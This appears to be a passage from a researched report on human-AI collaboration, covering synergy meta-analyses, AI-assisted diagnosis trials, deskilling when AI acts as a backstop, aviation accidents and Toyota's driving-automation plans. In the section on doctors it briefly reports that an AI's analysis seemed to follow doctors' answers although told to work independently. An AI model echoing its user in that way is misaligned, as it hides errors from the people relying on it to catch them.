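Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but these measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or essay quality. To combine the results, they convert each one into an effect size. The one used here, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means one group averaged 5 points more than the other. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

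*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older types that classify or predict. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis mostly covers designs with a human in charge.

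People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called human augmentation. Human-AI synergy requires the combination to beat both the person and the AI alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both the person and the AI working alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but better than the person alone (g = 0.74). Adding the sizes of the last two effects puts the AI very roughly 1.3 standard deviations ahead of an unaided person, and the AI's help closed a little under three-fifths of that gap.

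In two tasks with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI, people improved on the AI's accuracy only where they were better than it at the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Such people also lose less accuracy by trusting themselves too much, because they are right in most of their disagreements with the AI.

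In October 2026, the same three researchers released a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. The October run pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53).

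Only 171 of those effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. In these experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The loss is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. Both analyses therefore found an average loss, but they don't show that it is growing.

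Using AI agents for the analysis is a source of error. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those made after full reading, and found no wrong numbers among the results it checked. But models from different companies may make the same mistakes, and the researchers call these checks a "sanity check". Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so 0.53 may be too high.

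Both analyses also measure performance only by scores on the task set in each experiment, usually a short one, and the 2026 estimates don't show what happens to learning or skill over time. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, though these may be the tasks where collaboration is most needed. Experiments that test the AI alone may also differ from the rest, perhaps because researchers are more likely to include that test where the AI is already good.

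### Errors that differ, and a way to tell who is right

A combination can beat the better party only if the two make different mistakes. In the example of the 90 per cent AI and the 70 per cent person, if their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 3 questions in 100, so choosing between their answers can't be right more than 97 per cent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong on about 7 questions in 100, the limit would fall to 93 per cent, and the person would be right in only about a ninth of the disagreements. If the person got every question wrong that the AI did, the limit would be 90 per cent and the person could add nothing.

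Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that such overlap becomes more likely as the AI's advantage over people grows. They reviewed earlier studies in which an AI explained its recommendations, and in every study that allowed the comparison, the AI alone did better than people with its help. In one study of detecting deceptive reviews, people scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent.

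When a human and an AI make different errors, combining their judgements helps only if someone can tell who is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model rules that pick an answer based on how confident the human and the AI each are. They argue that once the two's errors overlap beyond a certain threshold, no such rule can beat the better of them, because most disagreements then arise on questions where neither has good evidence.

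Their formula for the threshold is an approximation that works only when both parties are barely better than guessing. For two parties that are each right 80 per cent of the time, it gives a correlation of 3.2, though a correlation can't exceed 1. Their data on image labelling still support the general idea. Pairs of people and AI models whose errors overlapped less gained 4.2 percentage points over the better of the two alone, while pairs with more overlap gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger where one party's confidence was a much better guide to accuracy than the other's.

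These gains came from a formula that weighed the two answers and chose between them. A person who makes the final decision has to do that weighing by intuition, so getting the same gains may mean giving the final say to the formula instead. The model doesn't cover discussion, in which a doctor and an AI might reach an answer that neither had at first.

Explaining an AI's advice may not help people judge it. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 participants, who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, to leave room for the two together to do better than either alone. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did so. But adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence did not improve performance further. Explanations made people more likely to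 accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations also made no significant difference, whereas *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over unaided people when the AI gave explanations. Both findings could be right if explanations mainly make people accept more advice, since that would raise scores whenever the AI is usually right without helping anyone catch its mistakes.

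### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Medical diagnosis has produced several randomised trials that also scored the AI alone. The doctors in these trials read written case descriptions and did not treat patients. The scoring differed between trials, so the rows below should not be compared with each other:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
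| Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In every trial, the AI alone scored highest and doctors with the AI came second. Using the AI closed about an eighth of the gap between doctors without it and the AI alone in Goh and colleagues' trial, half in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, and 70 per cent in the trial in Pakistan of doctors trained to use language models.

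The AI-alone figures are weaker evidence than the others. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a critical review, notes that the comparison with AI alone was only exploratory in Goh and colleagues' trial. Everett and colleagues took 30 of the AI's answers from sessions with doctors, and the AI's lead over doctors who used it was small enough to be chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found that doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone, but called the evidence highly uncertain.

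Bentegeac and colleagues gave difficult cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and had one group answer before and after seeing a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5. When the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, doctors rejected the good advice more than half the time, correcting 85 of 178 answers. They were rarely misled, and of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

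In the same trial, the group with AI was right 25 per cent of the time before seeing any suggestion, against 37 per cent for the group without it. The AI group had somewhat more trainees, and its doctors may also have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The trial can't separate these explanations, but because of the gap, comparing the AI group's final answers with its own first answers would exaggerate what the AI contributed.

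People also rely on AI too much. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. They also cite a study in which recruiters read CVs less carefully and did worse with a high-quality AI than with a deliberately imperfect one. If a better AI makes people less careful, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though they need to be more discerning for their disagreements with it to improve the results.

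One defence of the human role is that the collaboration in these trials was badly designed. Everett and colleagues tested two designs, in which doctors saw the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own judgement. Overall scores were about the same, but doctors who saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the doctor went first, the researchers saw signs that the AI's analysis followed the doctor's answers, although they had instructed it to work independently, and this would keep it from catching the doctor's errors.

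Other evidence suggests that design matters. A radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format of the AI's advice strongly affected how much doctors gained from it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that reviewing a case alongside the AI's output worked better than passing the case from one party to the other. But the meta-analysis found synergy less often than expected.

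Training is a less certain remedy. Doctors in both groups of the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. The trial therefore shows how much access to the AI helped trained doctors, but not whether the training helped.

That trial also provides some of the best evidence that doctors know things the AI misses. LUMS, the Pakistani university whose researchers led it, reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31 per cent of cases, which involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who could recognise those cases in advance would add a lot. But the researchers identified them afterwards, and because both scores vary, doctors would do better in some cases by chance even if the AI were better at every kind of case.

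Written cases may also leave out part of what a doctor contributes. Someone has already examined the patient, asked the questions and recorded the important facts, so the doctor and the AI start with the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or avoiding a question. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of language models in medicine in which the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the doctors more experienced. The AI's lead in these trials may therefore be larger than its lead in a real clinic.

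### What happened in chess

In chess, the human contribution can shrink once machines play better than people. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, against opponents that included grandmasters working with computers. The amateurs weren't great players, but they contributed by running the programs well and deciding which one to believe.

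Gwern's history of advanced chess shows that that advantage did not last. Even a player who only enters the program's moves, and gets one in 500 wrong, will make an error in about 8 per cent of 40-move games. Good human judgement could make up for these entry errors while programs still made mistakes that a person could spot, but stronger programs made fewer such mistakes.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine. The rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. A human player also has no information about the position that the program lacks, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient may know something the AI does not. Once sensors and records give the AI the same information, diagnosis becomes more like chess.

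### Dividing the work instead of sharing each decision

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI answer the same question, and the person chooses between their answers. They could instead divide the job. Suppose a correct diagnosis requires both reading a scan correctly and taking a good history from the patient. The AI gets 95 per cent of scans and 70 per cent of histories right, and the person gets 70 per cent of scans and 90 per cent of histories right. If errors are independent, the AI alone succeeds 66.5 per cent of the time and the person alone 63 per cent, but together they succeed 85.5 per cent of the time if the AI reads the scans and the person takes the histories.

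Nobody has to settle disagreements, because the person and the AI answer different parts. But the gain lasts only while the person does some part better. If the AI improves to 92 per cent on histories, it succeeds 87.4 per cent of the time alone, which is more often than when the work is divided.

The experiments give this idea some support. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies in which people and AI divided the labour showed larger gains over people alone and better results on synergy. This comparison is exploratory. Researchers may have divided the labour mainly on tasks that suited it, and *AutoAnalysis* tested many such factors without correcting for the chance that some would look important by luck. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

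Humans and AI can also divide the job by case. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. His team tested 227 radiologists with an AI that was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one measure. Its advice did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and advice the AI was unsure of did harm. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

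This proposal works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models gave confidence levels of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right. A model like that would keep almost every case, including many it should pass on to a human. A hospital could instead check which kinds of case the AI got wrong in the past and send those to a human, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the model or the hospital's patients changed.

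Dividing the work keeps a human contribution, but people give up control of part of the task. The AI is in charge of the scans in one example and the cases it is confident about in the other, and the person is in charge of the rest. That part is a human-primary design only if a person does the work and the AI assists. It also shrinks as the AI improves, unless some of the job depends on information or wishes that only people can supply.

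Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what to want from checking whether an answer is good, both of which people often call judgement. Nearly all of these experiments test the ability to reach or check a correct answer. A doctor who asks whether a patient would accept a painful treatment for a few more months of life is using the first kind of judgement, which more accurate diagnosis does not replace.

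## Whether a backstop preserves human skill or hides its loss

A person can correct a better AI only while they still have the skill, and working alongside the AI may erode it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators in industrial plants and aircraft gradually lose the skill they need to take over when automatic controls do the routine work. These are machine-primary designs, with the human standing by to take over.

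### How people who only watch lose their skill

Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving an industrial process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly. Inexperienced ones overshot, corrected and overshot again. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system "may now be an inexperienced one", she wrote. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

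Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand. Later monitors would not have that experience.

### Why doing the task may not be enough practice

This argument doesn't seem to apply to human-primary designs, because the person does the work all day. A Guardian driver steers every mile and already knows what the surrounding traffic is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to gain that kind of knowledge.

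But doing a task most of the time doesn't give practice at every part of it. Ordinary driving involves a lot of lane-keeping and very little recovery from skids, and the backstop takes over in a skid. Skids would be rare without a backstop too, but the driver would have to deal with each one.

People also learn less from errors that a backstop corrects. A driver who brakes late on a wet road and stops just short of the car in front learns to leave more space. If the software brakes first, and smoothly, the driver may not notice the mistake. Bainbridge observed that people controlling a process by hand often correct their own errors because they see the effects within seconds. She suggested that designers might need to build such feedback into automatic equipment.

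People may also try less hard when they know a check will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this by comparing searches with and without software that marks likely targets. With the software, people found more of the targets it marked and about as many of those it left unmarked. A less careful search should have made them miss more of the unmarked targets. The researchers still thought the prospect of help might have influenced the first search. Reduced effort is also one possible reason why doctors who expected AI advice gave weaker first answers in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial.

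### How a good backstop hides a threefold decline

Suppose a driver makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, each of which would cause a crash if nothing corrected it. The backstop misses 1 per cent of them. Over the years the driver gets worse and makes 300 such errors. The last row shows what happens if the software improves over the same period and misses only 0.2 per cent:

| Per million miles | Driver's errors | Crashes with the backstop | Crashes with it switched off |
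|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| After the driver's decline | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| After the decline, with better software | 300 | 0.6 | 300 |

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would go from one crash in 100 years to one in about 33, and neither the driver nor an insurer could see that change in a single driving record. An insurer with 10,000 such customers would see crashes rise from 100 to 300 a year if the software stayed the same. With the better software, crashes would fall to 60 a year even though every driver had become three times as bad.

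Even after the decline, the driver is safer with the backstop than the original driver was alone, with 3 crashes per million miles instead of 100. The backstop would have to be off for almost a third of all miles before the declined driver did worse than if the backstop had never existed. But that assumes it switches off at random. If snow covers the sensors, the driver loses the software's help on the roads where driving is hardest.

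Bainbridge described a similar effect in machines. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a failing system by compensating for the fault until it is too large to control. She concluded that the automation should also monitor the system for unusual changes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) extends the problem to the whole workforce. It argues that data on AI use make it much easier to see people applying skills they already have than to see the next generation acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

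### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Some of the most direct evidence on human skill when AI is the backstop comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor steers the camera, and the AI marks possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

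Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some dates. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

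In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent. A hospital that compared only its days with and without AI would conclude that the software raised detection by about 3 points, although the doctors had detected more before AI arrived, at 28.4 per cent, than they did later with or without it. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues still suggest that a fall in unaided performance may explain part of the benefit that earlier randomised trials found for AI.

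The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. Busier doctors may spend less time inspecting the bowel, and the researchers had no data on inspection time. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. But the two centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls, so part of the fall could be unusually good results returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

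Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one direct study of the effect, which it called an early signal.

A larger trial then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a substitute for the adenoma rate that doesn't require laboratory tests:

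| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary.

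The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Their margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into their careers by the last phase, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held up.

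If AI did cause the Polish fall, reduced effort or attention seems a more likely explanation than forgotten skill, since these doctors had decades of practice and still worked without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and a later mammography experiment by Du-Crow in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Attention may recover once the AI has gone for good, but a driver whose backstop fails without warning has no time to readjust.

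### Learners who never acquire the skill

The doctors in these trials had all learned to do colonoscopies before the AI arrived. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", where learners don't develop a skill because the AI does the thinking that would have taught it to them. It also describes "mis-skilling", where people pick up the AI's errors.

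*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, a chatbot like ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the third group. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

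PsyPost reports that students using GPT Base copied its answers, including wrong ones, and misjudged how much they had learned. That fits a warning in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a theoretical paper by Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), that people may not notice their own loss of skill. GPT Base was not a backstop, because students could have it do the exercise. GPT Tutor came closer to keeping the human in charge, because students still had to solve the problems.

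In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, mostly junior, two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

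Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Left the coding to it | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more as they went along | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug their code | 31 minutes | 24% |
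| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got code from it, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

The third pattern, in which the AI dealt with errors as they came up, is the closest to a backstop, and its users were the slowest and scored lowest. But each pattern had only about four people on average. Participants chose how to use the AI, so weaker programmers may have relied on it more. The quiz came right after an hour or less of work, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years on the job. It did test debugging and code reading, which people would need to oversee AI agents that write software.

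Two other studies found similar associations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles without AI, then let them request help, then tested them without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse on the final test, and people asked more often when they had to give up less to get it. With a backstop that steps in unasked, they give up even less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that enforces no limit on AI use. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI.

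### Two crashes in which pilots lacked a protection they expected

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Normally, the computers prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back. This protection resembles the fighter-jet envelope that Pratt used to explain Guardian.

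The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The report suggested that the pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. It also noted that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly this type of aircraft by hand at high altitude.

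Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 in good weather. The radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had chosen an unsuitable autopilot mode and then pulled the throttles back to idle. This stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed, but the pilot expected it to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. Speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft struck a sea wall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

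The board reported that Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and judged that more flying by hand might have helped this pilot notice the falling speed and add power.

Neither accident proves that the pilots had lost a skill. The Air France co-pilots had never had the relevant training, and the Asiana pilot was still learning to fly the 777. Both flights also mixed the two designs. On Air France 447 the autopilot had been flying, as in the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. But each crew was also flying without a protection that normally corrects a pilot's errors, as a backstop does in a human-primary design. A driver used to Guardian could face the same danger if it stopped working without a clear sign, which would break Bainbridge's rule that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

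### People who improved after using AI

Professional Go players got better after machines overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to rate their quality. Human moves improved markedly after AlphaGo beat a leading player in 2016, and players tried more new moves. They played these moves unaided, because tournament players are not allowed to consult a program during a game.

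This is good evidence that people can learn from a better machine, but the AI was not a backstop. Players learned from it between games and had to find their own moves during them. Professional players, who study throughout their careers, also have a far stronger reason to understand a program's choices than a driver has to understand why the car braked.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied something closer to a human-primary design, in which an AI suggested replies during customer-support chats and the workers decided what to send. With the AI, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. When the software went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The software had learned from the company's best workers, and chats often involve similar problems, so each suggestion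 gave a novice a good example to reuse.

Gains from AI don't always last, however. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but the improvement disappeared in later tasks without it. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants lost their new abilities when they lost access to AI.

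Colonoscopy trainees may also benefit. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent examinations than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could account for much of the result. Still, an AI that shows trainees a polyp they would have missed can teach them what to look for, unlike one that silently corrects a driver's steering.

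### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. After the software arrived, doctors did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations.

Practising without a backstop is also dangerous on a real road. In the masking example, a driver who keeps their skill has 1 crash per million miles with the backstop on and 100 with it off. If they switch it off for 5 per cent of their miles, they have about 6 crashes per million miles, twice as many as the driver whose skill has declined but who never switches it off. Practice on the road results in fewer crashes overall only if it takes up less than about 2 per cent of miles, or if the backstop often fails by itself.

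Simulators avoid that danger. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. People can't rehearse an unforeseen fault in any simulator, so she also advised training them in general strategies. After the Air France crash, the BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. Airline pilots already return to simulators regularly, but most private drivers never have to practise again after passing their test. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

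Rules on manual flying have weaker support. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. It did not prevent the Asiana crash six months later. In an experiment published in 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A rule requiring hand-flying won't necessarily exercise those skills.

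Changing how the AI helps has better experimental support, at least for learners. GPT Tutor's hints largely prevented the harm that GPT Base did, and programmers who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code remembered much more of what they had done. A car could similarly tell the driver after each intervention what it had corrected and what would otherwise have happened. The driver would then learn some of what the correction had kept them from learning, but none of the studies above tested this approach on a backstop that overrides the human.

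Regular unaided tests can reveal a decline in skill, but one doctor's ordinary work provides too few cases to show it quickly. To reliably detect a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the first three months, and at that pace each set would take about five years. Testing doctors on recordings in which experts have already marked every polyp would be quicker. But people may try harder in a test than on an ordinary day, so a test could miss a decline caused mainly by reduced effort.

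A record of the backstop's interventions would not have that problem, because it covers ordinary days. In the masking example, interventions rise from about 1 to 3 a year for someone driving 10,000 miles. A driver who had not declined would still have about an 8 per cent chance of 3 or more in a single year, so the carmaker would need several years of data before warning anyone. False interventions would make a decline even harder to detect. At the rate of 120 per million miles used earlier, they would outnumber the 99 genuine ones before the driver declined, and the total would less than double when genuine interventions tripled.

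## Whether competition, liability and law leave room for human-primary designs

People keep a skill only while somebody still wants them to do the task. Whether drivers keep driving and programmers keep programming depends on what companies choose to sell and what the law allows. Toyota, for example, spent years arguing for keeping a human driver while competitors worked on driverless cars.

### What became of Guardian

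In January 2019, Toyota expected Guardian to reach the road in the early 2020s. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Toyota planned to offer it to rival carmakers, through licences or as complete systems, because Pratt thought it could save so many lives.

Toyota does not appear to have put Guardian on sale or cancelled it. A white paper from Toyota (2022) still treated it as a nearer-term project than Chauffeur. When the company's research institute let reporters ride in its research vehicles at a California racetrack in late 2023, it was still aiming for an engaged driver rather than robotaxis, according to Robotics and Automation News (2023). In April 2025 Pratt was still describing such a car as something to imagine, according to the transcript of *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future*. Toyota's undated *Automated Driving* page for Irish customers lists Guardian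 as still in development.

Toyota does not sell Guardian, its more ambitious human-primary design, but it does sell simpler ones. By 2022 automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance were standard on nearly every model it sold in the United States, and European rules have required emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping in all new cars since July 2024. Buyers and lawmakers have therefore accepted cheap human-primary designs that act rarely.

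Cost may explain why. Guardian needs many of the sensors of a fully self-driving car, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 2021 a Toyota executive, Hiroaki Okuchi, said that Level 4 was too expensive for cars that people own, so Toyota would start with Level 2 in those cars, according to MarkLines' *Toyota*. Many people who could afford the equipment would presumably pay more for software that also does the tedious part of the journey than for software that acts only in emergencies. But Toyota never gave buyers that choice, so Guardian's absence is not evidence that they rejected it.

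### Two plans from one company

Toyota published a new roadmap on 27 August 2026. From 2028, its private cars will use AI to make the driving decisions and will let people take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*. Toyota will sell this system as "Level 2++", and the driver will still be responsible. Commercial vehicles are to reach Level 4 by 2030, but Toyota aims to bring Level 4 vehicles to market in fiscal year 2027 as part of its work on the e-Palette, an electric shuttle.

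On 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo announced that Toyota would build driverless taxis for Waymo's service, based on its electric bZ4X and fitted with Waymo's equipment at the factory. Testing will begin in Japan in 2027, and Britain and other markets will follow. The first fleet will be small, and neither company has given the number of vehicles or named the cities, according to Motor1's *Toyota And Waymo Join Forces To Launch Driverless bZ4X Fleet In 2027*. Toyota's announcement also commits the two companies to keep exploring self-driving technology for privately owned cars, which contradicts Motor1's report that Toyota's work on private cars lies outside the deal.

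Neither plan is human-primary, because the taxis have no driver and the AI drives the private cars while a person supervises. Competition may have helped push Toyota this way. A Turkish news report, *Toyota, Yapay Zeka Tabanlı Yeni Nesil Otonom Sürüşü 2028'de Ticarileştirecek*, describes Tesla and Chinese carmakers as the leaders in this kind of AI, and forecasts that Nissan will sell cars that use it in 2027 and Honda in 2028.

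Toyota's private cars will have an unusual second layer of software that blocks the AI when it breaks rules that engineers set in advance. This resembles Toyota's earlier proposal to have Guardian check self-driving systems. The backstop remains, but it now checks software instead of a human driver. The person becomes the last check on software that rarely fails, which is the job Pratt designed Guardian to avoid.

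Clubic, citing Reuters, reports that Toyota thinks its supervised system could prevent about 60 per cent of road deaths and injuries. Waymo claims 82 per cent fewer injury crashes with nobody at the wheel. The figures are hard to compare because Toyota's is a forecast and Waymo's is a record from selected cities, but Toyota is not claiming that its system will match a driverless one.

### Why taxis lose the driver first

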